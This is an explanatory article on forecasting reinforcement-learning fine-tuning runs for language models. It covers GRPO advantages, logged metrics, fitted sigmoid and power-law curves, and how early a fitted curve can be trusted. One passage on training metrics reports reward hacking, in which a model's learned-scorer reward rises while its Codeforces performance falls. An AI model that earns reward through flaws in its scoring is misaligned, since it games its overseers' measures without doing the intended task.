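# Predicting the outcome of reinforcement-learning fine-tuning from its early steps

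## How a reinforcement-learning run works and what can be forecast about it

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. By then, the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, in most cases, to imitate worked answers. During fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and the training software changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers use the method most for mathematics and programming, because software can score those answers automatically by comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against unit tests. This kind of score is called a verifiable reward. No such check exists for qualities such as helpfulness, so developers usually train a second model to score them.

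A run repeats this cycle many times, often thousands, and can be expensive. In an early public example, DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, a model that went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning, on 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). That is 101,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour), or $202,000 at the rental price the company assumed. Newer figures for large runs are of the same order of magnitude. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports about 97,000 GPU-hours for the final training stages of Olmo 3 32B Think, an open reasoning model, including a shorter stage of preference tuning. Its developers then continued their best run for 21 more days on 224 GPUs (*Olmo 3*, 2025), or roughly another 113,000 GPU-hours.

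Many runs are far smaller. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) lists about 44 hours on 256 H100s for a 32-billion-parameter model, or some 11,000 GPU-hours, and *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) lists 240 to 288 GPU-hours per run for models of 7 to 8 billion. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) the released reinforcement-learning run lasted 40 steps and took 763 GPU-hours, against about 17,205 for the imitation stage before it. (The chips differ, so these hours are only roughly comparable.)

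Morrison and colleagues found that 91 to 93% of the reinforcement-learning compute for Olmo 3 went into development (trial settings, failed runs and comparisons of reward designs) rather than the released run. A developer who could tell a quarter of the way through a development run that it would fail could stop it and save the other three quarters of its compute.

### One training step

Each training step described in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts by drawing 48 mathematics problems, the prompts, from a set of about 52,000. The model writes 16 complete answers, or rollouts, to each prompt, 768 in all. The answers to one problem differ because a language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each answer may use up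 to 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the solution. A checking program discards the reasoning, compares the final answer with the known one, and gives +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't.

Most of the computing goes into producing rollouts. In this set-up, 64 of the 80 GPUs only produced rollouts, and the other 16 computed the weight updates. For Olmo 3 32B Think, Morrison and colleagues attribute 87% of the energy of the final stages to producing rollouts, and the GPUs that updated the weights sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for rollouts.

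The software next has to turn scores into a direction of change. A raw score is a poor guide, since a correct answer to an easy problem says little about what the model should do differently. Older methods trained a second network to estimate the score to expect at each point. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind R1-Zero and the ancestor of many later recipes, uses the other answers to the same prompt instead. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the result, the *advantage* of a rollout, as

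advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Take a group of 16 rollouts with 4 correct, and count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The mean is 4/16 = 0.25. A correct answer lies 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below. The average squared distance from the mean is (4 × 0.75² + 12 × 0.25²)/16 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. So each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The 16 advantages add up to zero. Scores of +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0 give exactly the same advantages, because the division removes the scale. (Software that divides by 15 rather than 16 inside the standard deviation gets +1.68 and −0.56.)

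Rare outcomes have larger advantages, positive or negative. If only one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is +3.87, while each of the 15 wrong answers has an advantage of −0.26. If only one of the 16 is wrong, its advantage is −3.87.

The update then raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. All tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so the update also reinforces any mistakes within a correct answer. Clipping limits the size of the change. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in the direction the advantage pushes it, that token stops contributing to the update. The next step starts from the new weights.

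If all 16 answers are correct, every score equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero when all 16 are wrong. Such a group takes as much compute as any other, but its scores contribute nothing to the update because they don't distinguish better answers from worse ones. How often this happens depends on how well the model already does. If it solves a problem 95% of the time, 44% of its groups of 16 will be all correct (0.95 to the 16th power). At 99%, the share is 85%. If it solves a problem only 1% of the time, 85% of its groups will be all wrong.

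In *DeepSeek-R1*, accuracy on the three easier levels of a standard set of mathematics problems quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90% during training. As more groups of answers to easy prompts become entirely correct, the useful signal comes from a shrinking set of harder prompts. Khatri and colleagues left out of the update any group whose answers all received the same reward, and in a separate experiment they stopped using any prompt once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. Each change raised the level at which performance stopped improving.

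### What a run logs

Developers monitor a run by plotting a few measurements as training proceeds. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier model of the Olmo family, plots reward, divergence from a reference model and response length alongside benchmark scores. The table lists the measurements usually plotted. In this field, "policy" means the model being trained.

| Quantity | Definition | From a published run |
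|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Mean score of the rollouts in the current step | R1-Zero: correctness plus a reward for the right format, with equal weight |
| Held-out pass rate | Share of sampled answers that the check accepts, averaged over prompts from the training source that the model never trains on | Khatri and colleagues: 1,000 prompts, 16 answers each, every 100 steps |
| Benchmark accuracy | Share of correct answers on a separate, usually public, test | R1-Zero on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest: 15.6% at the start, 77.9% after training |
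| Response length | Mean number of tokens per rollout | Olmo 3 reasoning models: over 10,000 |
| Truncation rate | Share of rollouts that hit the length limit before they finish | An 8-billion-parameter model of Khatri and colleagues: under 5% for most of training |
| Policy entropy | Average uncertainty of the next-token distribution: −Σ p log p over the possible tokens, averaged over positions | Fell over training in all experiments of Khatri and colleagues |
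| KL divergence from the starting model | Average of log(p now / p at the start) over tokens that the current model samples | Zero at the first step by definition |

Entropy, computed with natural logarithms, is zero when the model puts all its probability on one next token and 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two. KL divergence measures how far the model's token probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, and many recipes subtract a small multiple of it from the reward to slow the drift. DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the divergence in that run's penalty measures drift from a recent version, not from the starting model.

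Training reward and held-out pass rate can diverge in either direction. Runs usually repeat their prompts, so the model can learn particular problems and score higher on them than it would on new ones. If a run drops easy prompts, the remaining ones are harder, and the average training reward can stall while the model is still improving. Training reward is also noisier, since the average over a step of 48 prompts has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, and the next step uses 48 different prompts. With 1,000 held-out prompts, the standard error is at most 1.6 points, and much of it cancels when comparing two measurements because the prompts stay the same.

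Total reward can also rise without the model solving more problems, because the reward may include other terms. The training of the full DeepSeek-R1, for example, added a bonus for keeping to one language. With a learned scorer, reward and performance can move in opposite directions. DeepSeek-AI shows a run against its helpfulness scorer in which the reward keeps rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. This is reward hacking, in which the model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task.

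Held-out pass rate avoids most of these problems, and Khatri and colleagues chose to forecast it. Measuring it requires extra sampling, so it is measured infrequently. At one measurement per 100 steps, their longest run of 7,400 steps yields about 74 points. Held-out pass rate also doesn't show how the model will do on other material. In their runs with small batches, benchmark scores stopped improving while the held-out pass rate kept rising. Benchmarks are also often tiny. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by over 3 percentage points. A forecast of "accuracy" is hard to check afterwards unless it specifies which of these measures it means.

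### Level, ranking and timing

Forecasting a reinforcement-learning run can mean predicting any of several things, and a method that predicts one can be useless for another.

A *level* forecast predicts the value of a logged quantity at a given budget, such as the held-out pass rate after 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues made this forecast by fitting a curve that rises and then saturates to the first half of such a run. The budget's unit matters because a step with long answers takes more compute than a step with short ones. If answers grow longer during training, the curve has a different shape when plotted against steps than against GPU-hours. A level forecast should also be more accurate than the simple baseline of repeating the last observed value.

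A *ranking* forecast predicts which of several runs will finish ahead. In one way this is easier than predicting their levels, because an error that affects all the runs equally doesn't change their order. If every predicted pass rate is 5 points too high, the ranking is still right. But a run that is behind early on can finish ahead. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the run with the longer limit improved more slowly at first but later overtook the other. And if two runs will finish a point apart, level forecasts accurate to within 2 points aren't precise enough to choose between them.

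A *timing* forecast predicts the step at which a behaviour, such as reward hacking, begins. A mild example is R1-Zero's use of the word "wait" when it went back over its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Pass rate alone would not have shown when the spike would come. Some behaviours never appear, so a timing forecast has to include the chance that the behaviour won't occur during the run.

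The evidence for any of these comes from before the run, from the run itself, or from other runs. Measurements before the run require the least compute. One round of sampling from the starting model shows how often it solves each training prompt, which can be used to calculate the share of groups that will provide any training signal at the first step. Morrison and colleagues mention that the Olmo 3 developers used such pass rates to remove prompts that were too easy for the starting model. These measurements don't show how the model responds to training.

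The run's own prefix, the part the forecaster has already seen, reflects the actual recipe, meaning everything that determines the run apart from chance: the starting model, the prompts and their order, the loss function and the settings. Its weakness is that it can only show effects that have already begun. At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. No curve fitted to the first 8,000 steps could have predicted that jump. A forecaster who knew of the change in advance could at least have widened the forecast's range around that step.

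Other completed runs can fill part of the gap, since they show what happened later in a similar case. DeepSeek-AI experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model before committing to one with 660 billion, and the Olmo 3 team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Such runs are more informative the more similar they are to the run being forecast, and a change in model size is a large difference. Repeated runs of an identical recipe give the cleanest comparison. Khatri and colleagues trained one recipe three times to measure how much the outcome varies by chance alone. Few developers do the same because runs are so expensive, so a forecaster will more often have only one unfinished run and its held-out pass rate.

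## Fitting a curve to the reward

A forecaster with one unfinished run can make a level forecast by choosing a formula with a few adjustable numbers, setting them so that the curve passes close to the pass rates seen so far, and reading off its value at the planned budget. Khatri and colleagues use a sigmoid, a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

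Here C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the held-out pass rate at that point. R0 is the pass rate at the start. A, the asymptote, is the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit, so A − R0 is the total gain. The rest of the formula gives the share of that gain reached at compute C. When C equals C_mid, the midpoint, the term (C_mid/C)^B is 1 for any B, so the share is one half.

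The exponent B sets the steepness of the curve. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is about 10 times for B = 1.92 and about 56 times for B = 1.09. The S shape is clearest on a logarithmic compute axis, where every doubling has the same width, so some papers call the formula a log-sigmoid.

### From measurements to a fitted curve

Khatri and colleagues fit the curve to held-out pass rates, which they measure every 100 steps on 1,000 prompts with 16 answers each. They leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which in most of their runs is about one pass through the training prompts. The reward rises quickly and almost in a straight line during that pass, and follows a sigmoid only afterwards. Less stable recipes also tend to stall or fluctuate early on. The cut-off is a rule of thumb, chosen because later cut-offs left too few points to fit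 and earlier ones included noisy data.

That leaves A, B and C_mid to find. Khatri and colleagues report that fitting all three at once is difficult, likely because a high asymptote with a late midpoint can look much like a low asymptote with an early midpoint over a short prefix. They therefore search a grid of every value of A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, and 100 evenly spaced values of C_mid from 100 to 40,000 GPU-hours. For each of the 7,100 combinations, a standard curve-fitting routine finds the best B. The final curve is the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from the measured pass rates.

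The limits of the grid are an assumption too. This search can't return an asymptote above 0.80, even if a higher one would fit the data better, so a forecaster whose best fit lies at the edge should widen the grid and try again. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, use looser limits. They fix R0 at the starting model's measured score and require only that A lie between 0 and 1. Because the curve is linear in A, a short formula gives the best A for any B and C_mid. They find B and C_mid with a numerical search from several starting points.

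### A worked example

Khatri and colleagues call their recommended recipe ScaleRL. For its standard version, on a model with 8 billion parameters, they report A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. They don't give R0, so the example assumes 0.20, which makes the total gain 0.41.

At 8,000 GPU-hours, C_mid/C is 2,542/8,000 = 0.318, and raising it to the power 1.92 gives 0.111. The share of the gain is 1/(1 + 0.111) = 0.900, so the pass rate is 0.20 + 0.41 × 0.900 = 0.569. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the ratio is 0.159, which becomes 0.029 when raised to the same power. The share is then 0.972 and the pass rate is 0.598.

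Doubling the run from 4,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours adds 8 percentage points to the pass rate, doubling it again to 16,000 adds about 3, and doubling it to 32,000 adds less than 1. A developer deciding whether to extend the run would mostly want to know these differences. The assumed starting point has little effect on the late values. With R0 = 0.30 instead, the pass rate at 16,000 GPU-hours is 0.601.

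### Published values and their error margin

Khatri and colleagues list fitted values for the standard recipe and for versions that each differ from it in one respect. The standard recipe uses 16 answers per prompt, a batch of 768 answers per step and a limit of about 14,000 tokens per answer.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Token limit of about 32,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
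| 8 answers per prompt | 2,542 | 2.44 | 0.585 |
| 24 answers per prompt | 3,054 | 2.22 | 0.590 |
| 32 answers per prompt | 2,936 | 2.07 | 0.595 |
| Batch size 512 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |
| Mathematics and code together, mathematics score | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |
| Mathematics and code together, code score | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 |

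These numbers don't carry over to other projects. A is a pass rate on a particular set of prompts, and C_mid depends on the hardware (here Nvidia GB200 chips). Even the asymptotes in the last two rows are on different scales, because one is for mathematics problems and the other is for programming problems.

Khatri and colleagues trained the standard recipe three times to measure chance variation. The fitted A varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, and they adopted 0.02 as a reasonable error margin. By that standard, the asymptote of 0.645 with longer answers is distinguishable from 0.610, but the asymptote of 0.605 with the smaller batch isn't. The run with 8 answers per prompt is borderline. Its asymptote is 0.025 below the standard run's, though Khatri and colleagues describe the curves for different numbers of answers as essentially unchanged.

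Three runs are a small sample for setting a margin. A fourth run of the same recipe would have an even chance of falling outside the range of the first three, since it has a one-in-four chance of being the highest and the same chance of being the lowest. The spread may also differ between models. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained each of their models three times and measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that it failed. The standard deviation across the three runs was between 0.006 and 0.015 for models of the Qwen2.5 family, but 0.042 for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. These are spreads in a measured score, not a fitted asymptote, but they are a reason to check the 0.02 before using it for a different model.

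Khatri and colleagues give no margin of error for B, because its uncertainty depends on the value of A. When two recipes have asymptotes within 0.02 of each other, they compare B only after refitting both curves with the average A. The 0.02 margin covers only chance differences between runs, not the possibility that the formula has the wrong shape.

### The power law

For the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, researchers usually fit a power law. Written for a pass rate, it is

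R(C) = A − D/C^B

where D is a constant and the formula applies only above some minimum compute. Khatri and colleagues tried it on their longest run, which lasted 100,000 GPU-hours and used the batch size of 2,048. Fitted to the measurements between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave an asymptote of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually answer every problem correctly every time. The sigmoid gave 0.645 for the same measurements, and the run levelled off near 0.65. (That value lies well inside the search grid, so the limits of the grid did not produce it.)

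At high compute, though, the two formulas are the same. Write x for (C_mid/C)^B. The share of the gain in the sigmoid is 1/(1 + x), and when x is small this is very nearly 1 − x. Substituting it gives

R(C) ≈ R0 + (A − R0)(1 − x) = A − (A − R0) × C_mid^B / C^B

This is the power law with D = (A − R0) × C_mid^B. In the worked example, x is 0.029 at 16,000 GPU-hours, and both formulas give 0.598. At the midpoint, x is 1, and the power law gives 0.20, while the sigmoid gives 0.405. At 1,500 GPU-hours, the power law gives a negative value, which is impossible for a pass rate.

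This probably explains the asymptote of 1.0. In the middle of a sigmoid, the pass rate climbs in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute. A power law can approximate such a line only if its exponent is small and its asymptote is far above the data. The midpoint of the longest run was at 10,909 GPU-hours, so a fit that starts at 1,500 includes much of this middle part. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the power law only between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours, well past the midpoint, they got the right asymptote, but waiting that long leaves much less of the run to predict.

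The power law was also very sensitive to where the fit started. Starting at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500 lowered its asymptote from 1.0 to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. This run averaged about 13.5 GPU-hours per step, so the later start removed only about three of some 37 measurements. Including the first 1,500 GPU-hours also left the sigmoid's asymptote unchanged, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it first appears, because in this run it adds only one or two measurements. Fitting all 100,000 GPU-hours is a more demanding check, and it gave an asymptote of 0.655, within the error margin.

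### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

A simpler formula has no asymptote. The log-linear law is

R(C) = R0 + B_lin × ln(C/C_ref)

where C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting pass rate. Every doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points, B_lin × 0.69. Meta, in its April 2026 announcement of the model Muse Spark, reported log-linear growth of this kind for two measures, pass@1 (the ordinary pass rate) and pass@16 (the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts). The horizontal axis shows training steps. Both measures refer to the training data, so the trend is weaker evidence about new problems than a held-out pass rate would be.

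The log-linear law can't hold indefinitely, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but it describes the middle of a sigmoid well. At the midpoint, the sigmoid's slope against ln C is (A − R0) × B/4, or 0.197 in the worked example. The table compares that sigmoid with the power law derived from it above and with its tangent line at the midpoint.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Power law | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
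| 1,500 | 0.309 | −0.519 | 0.301 |
| 2,542 | 0.405 | 0.200 | 0.405 |
| 4,000 | 0.489 | 0.438 | 0.494 |
| 8,000 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.631 |
| 16,000 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.767 |
| 32,000 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.904 |

Up to 4,000 GPU-hours, the straight line stays within 1 percentage point of the sigmoid, a gap smaller than the sampling noise in many evaluations. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the line is 17 points too high. A developer who stopped measuring at 4,000 would have little basis for choosing between the two.

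Tan and colleagues also fit a straight line, but to the logarithm of the failure rate. They call the failure rate the test loss, L, and define it as one minus the pass rate. For a model with N parameters, their law is

ln L = −k(N) × ln C + E(N)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, not GPU-hours. E(N) sets the height of the line and k(N) sets its slope. The slope grows with model size but levels off: k(N) = K_max/(1 + N0/N). For the Qwen2.5 base models, fits to the early part of each run gave K_max = 0.135 and N0 = 13.1 billion. The slope is then 0.047 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.114 for a 72-billion-parameter model, so ten times the compute cuts the smaller model's failures by 10% and the larger model's by 23%.

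Without the logarithms, this law gives a pass rate of 1 − D/C^k, the power law of the previous section with its asymptote fixed at 1. Like the log-linear law, it sets no limit below 100%. Tan and colleagues still report that it explains more than 99% of the variation in their measurements for both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Run length may account for much of the difference from Khatri and colleagues. Tan and colleagues trained for about 100 steps of 512 prompts, or one pass through some 50,000 problems. Khatri and colleagues discarded roughly the first pass and fitted their curve to the rest. A law that describes the early climb well can still fail to predict a plateau that appears many passes later.

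In an appendix, Tan and colleagues describe an alternative that does level off. They noticed that their learning curves were slightly S-shaped even on logarithmic axes, and fitted

L = floor + λ / (1 + (D/D0)^β)

where D is now the number of training problems used, λ the largest reduction in failures that training can bring, and the floor depends on model size. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives exactly the sigmoid of Khatri and colleagues, with training problems in place of GPU-hours, λ as the total gain and D0 as the midpoint. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the fit put the total gain at 0.188 and the midpoint at about 3,700 problems. Tan and colleagues kept the simpler law in the main text because they could not yet determine how several parts of the S-shaped one depend on model size.

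### Deriving the curves from a model of training

All these formulas were first chosen because they fitted the data. Cheng and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid and the log-linear law from a simplified mathematical model of training, and the derivation shows when each can be expected to hold.

The derivation assumes that a language model answers a problem in two stages. It picks a strategy from a fixed list, such as simplifying an expression or searching through all cases, and then writes an answer using that strategy. Some strategies are valid for the problem, and the rest never earn a reward. Training moves the model's parameters continuously in the direction that increases expected reward, with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. The derivation lets the penalty's weight shrink towards zero.

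For the scaling laws, Cheng and colleagues add stronger assumptions. They assume that there is a single training prompt and that, from some moment on, the model stops getting better at carrying out a valid strategy, so all further improvement comes from choosing valid strategies more often. They also assume that all valid strategies are equally probable, as are all invalid ones. On the benchmark problems, they assume that the shift in strategy choice carries over and helps, while the model's skill at writing the answers doesn't change. They use training time as a proxy for compute.

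Under these assumptions only one number still changes, the probability u that the model picks a valid strategy. It grows at the rate

du/dt = K × [u(1 − u)]²

where K is practically constant. One factor u(1 − u) comes from the effect of the model's preferences on expected reward, and the other from the effect of a change in those preferences on the probability u. Both are small when u is near 0, because the model rarely tries anything that works, and again when u is near 1, because little is left to improve. Growth is therefore slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow at the end.

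The equation has an exact solution. If u equals p at the start, then

K × t = H(u) − H(p), with H(u) = (2u − 1)/(u(1 − u)) + 2 ln(u/(1 − u))

The exact solution differs from a log-sigmoid, in which ln(u/(1 − u)) plotted against the logarithm of time is a straight line with slope B. In the exact solution, that slope is u(1 − u) × (H(u) − H(p)), which keeps changing. With p = 0.1, the starting value that Cheng and colleagues use for illustration, the slope is 2.0 at u = 0.3, 3.6 at 0.6, 2.4 at 0.9 and 1.2 at 0.99.

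Over a short enough stretch the slope hardly changes, and both a log-sigmoid with a suitable B and C_mid and a straight line against ln C stay close to the solution. Cheng and colleagues prove that if u moves from a to b during the stretch, the largest error of either law is at most proportional to (b − a)², so halving a short stretch cuts the bound to about a quarter. Their figures for the bounds conflict. The main text puts them below 1% when u moves by up to 0.30, but an appendix gives 4.9 percentage points for the log-sigmoid and 1.75 for the straight line when u moves from 0.65 to 0.95. The appendix figures also show that the log-sigmoid doesn't always have the smaller bound.

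The theorems guarantee that some curve of each kind fits a given stretch, but not that the same curve fits the next one. In the example above, a forecaster who fitted the curve around u = 0.6 would extend it with an exponent of 3.6 into a region where the true slope falls to 1.2. Even with the right asymptote, the forecaster would predict that the reward levels off far too soon. Real runs also have thousands of prompts of varying difficulty and a model that is still learning to carry out its strategies, so a close fit isn't evidence that the assumed mechanism is at work.

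The fitted values call for the same caution. Cheng and colleagues point out that A may not be the level at which training would end, and that C_mid is the compute at which the fitted curve is halfway between R0 and A, not an observed start of saturation. Their own fits show that a short prefix can determine these values only loosely. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both laws, the sigmoid and the straight line, on each of five benchmarks. With compute in GPU-hours, R², the share of variation explained, never differed by more than 0.04 between the two, which gave little reason to prefer either. With compute in training steps, the largest gap was 0.07, in favour of the sigmoid, which has one more adjustable parameter.

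For the mathematics-only run on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, the best-fitting asymptote was 1.000, the highest value allowed, and the curve's midpoint was near the end of the data. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Cheng and colleagues fitted the same scores from the mixed-problem run twice, and got an asymptote of 0.485 when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they measured it in steps. The two asymptotes would have been equal if GPU-hours had grown exactly as a power of the number of steps. In these runs GPU-hours nearly did, but the small departure from that relation moved the apparent limit of the model's performance by about 10 percentage points.

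In such cases, only later measurements can show which candidate curve fits better. When Cheng and colleagues continued both runs to step 350, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the mixed run levelled off much as its sigmoid had predicted.

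## How early a fitted curve can be trusted

Any forecasting formula can be tested on a finished run by fitting the curve to only the first part and comparing its extension with the pass rates that followed. Khatri and colleagues did this for their long runs, usually fitting the first half, and found that the later measurements lay close to the curve whenever the recipe was stable. This is good evidence for forecasts made that late in a run, but much weaker evidence for earlier ones, because in the main tests about nine-tenths of the total gain had already happened by the end of the fitted part.

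### Three tests on long runs

The shortest tests used 16,000-GPU-hour runs of the 8-billion-parameter model, with the sigmoid fitted up to 8,000 GPU-hours. They covered the three repeats of the standard recipe and several variants that each undid one design choice, such as the loss function or the way answer length was limited. A longer test used the 100,000-GPU-hour run with a batch size of 2,048, fitted up to 50,000. The last test used Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model (one that activates only some of its parameters for each token), fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked at 45,000.

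Khatri and colleagues describe the match as close in all of these tests but give no error figure. A test was more demanding if simpler forecasts would have missed by more, so the table compares the sigmoid's forecast with two simpler ones. The first repeats the curve's value at the end of the fit. The second continues from there in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, with the sigmoid's slope at that point. The calculations use the published A, B and C_mid and assume a starting pass rate R0 of 0.20.

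| Run | Fit ends (GPU-hours) | Check (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain at each | Last value repeated | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90%, 97% | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.618 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93%, 98% | 0.614 | 0.635 | 0.648 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90%, 98% | 0.659 | 0.700 | 0.737 |

In the longest test, the sigmoid predicts a rise of only 0.021 over 50,000 GPU-hours (0.016 with R0 = 0.30), about the same as the 0.02 error margin that Khatri and colleagues use for asymptotes. A forecaster who repeated the last value would have missed by about 0.02, and one who drew the straight line would have missed by 0.013. The error margin describes differences between separate runs. A single run's curve is less noisy, so a rise of this size should still be visible in a plot. But the predictions of these three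 different methods are too close for the test to strongly support any one of them.

A forecast's skill score is one minus the ratio of its error to the error of repeating the last observed value. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than repetition scores 0. An error of 0.01 would score 0.52 in the 100,000-GPU-hour test and 0.76 in the Scout test, where the remaining rise was twice as large.

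Of the three, the Scout test is the most informative. The fitted curve was checked at almost three times the compute used to fit it, and both simple alternatives would have missed by about 0.04, in opposite directions. The run with a token limit of about 32,000 may have been an even harder test, because its curve reached its midpoint late, at 11,272 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve up to half the run's target budget, and their larger runs lasted between 30,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. If this run lasted 30,000 GPU-hours, the fit ended when 63% of the gain had been made, and the curve had to predict a further rise of about 0.10. If it lasted 100,000, the predicted rise would be only about 0.02.

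The tests rule out some possibilities even where the predicted rise was small. The longest run neither collapsed nor began a second climb in the 50,000 GPU-hours after the fit ended, which no curve fitted to the first half could have guaranteed. The run is also evidence against the power law, which had an asymptote of 1.0 when fitted to the same first half. A power law with that asymptote, fitted to points on the sigmoid between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, reaches about 0.68 at 100,000 GPU-hours. That is roughly 0.045 above the sigmoid, more than twice the error margin.

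The successful tests are less varied than their number suggests. The variants that undid one design choice all had asymptotes within 0.02 of each other, so they tested nearly the same curve many times. The successes also come from recipes that stayed stable. When Khatri and colleagues compared their recipe with four published ones, the extended runs followed the fitted curves for stable recipes such as their own and that of MiniMax, a Chinese developer. The GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit, and a rising sigmoid cannot represent such a decline. The tests therefore support a forecast of where the pass rate will end if the run remains stable.

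### Why a shorter prefix fails

Stopping a run at 3,000 GPU-hours would save more compute than stopping at 8,000, but very different curves can be almost identical over the first 3,000 GPU-hours. The table compares the published curve for the standard recipe (A = 0.61, B = 1.92, C_mid = 2,542) with one that has a much higher asymptote (A = 0.70, B = 1.69, C_mid = 3,185). Both start from R0 = 0.20.

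| GPU-hours | A = 0.61 | A = 0.70 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.000 |
| 2,000 | 0.359 | 0.356 | −0.002 |
| 2,500 | 0.402 | 0.400 | −0.002 |
| 3,000 | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.000 |
| 4,000 | 0.489 | 0.498 | +0.009 |
| 8,000 | 0.569 | 0.613 | +0.044 |
| 16,000 | 0.598 | 0.669 | +0.071 |

Between 1,500 and 3,000 GPU-hours, the curves are never more than 0.003 apart. By 16,000 they differ by 0.07, which could easily determine whether a run is worth continuing. The rival curve has a larger total gain but approaches it more slowly, so its early values are nearly the same.

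The measurements aren't precise enough to separate the two. Each one grades 16,000 answers. The sampling error is largest when every answer has an even chance of being correct, and the standard error is then √(0.25/16,000), or about 0.004. That is larger than the biggest gap between the curves in the prefix. (The larger error from the choice of prompts hardly matters here, since the prompts stay the same.)

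Averaging over several measurements helps only a little. There are about eleven between 1,500 and 3,000 GPU-hours. If the forecaster knew that one of these two curves was correct and chose the one with the smaller sum of squared differences from the measurements, the choice would still be wrong about one time in four with a standard error of 0.004. In practice there are far more than two candidate curves, and the run itself also fluctuates.

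Grading more answers would reduce the noise, but cutting the standard error to 0.001 takes 16 times as many answers. That is 256,000 per measurement, more than three times the 76,800 that training produces in the 100 steps between measurements. Even then, a rival curve with an asymptote of 0.65 would be harder to exclude because it would lie closer to the true curve.

Extending the prefix from 3,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours shrinks the possible error far more than extra sampling at 3,000 would. Some ambiguity remains, because a curve with A = 0.63, B = 1.73 and C_mid = 2,726 stays within 0.006 of the standard recipe's curve from 1,500 to 8,000 GPU-hours. But the two differ by only 0.012 at 16,000. An asymptote of 0.70 no longer fits, since a curve with that asymptote rises either too slowly over the early measurements or too far over the later ones.

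Small-scale experiments have the same limit. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to very small models, and 2,000 steps take 160 GPU-hours for one with 50 million parameters. Most of its runs ended before the curve flattened. The paper concludes that such runs can't reliably identify the sigmoid's ceiling, so it uses a log-linear law for them instead. Only the runs of a 20-million-parameter model contained enough information to determine the sigmoid.

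A forecaster can see this problem in the grid search over asymptotes, which shows how well the best curve for each asymptote matches the data. If curves with asymptotes of 0.61 and 0.70 match about equally well, the forecast should be a range that includes both, rather than only the best fit. This range covers only sigmoids, so it would be too narrow if the true curve has another shape.

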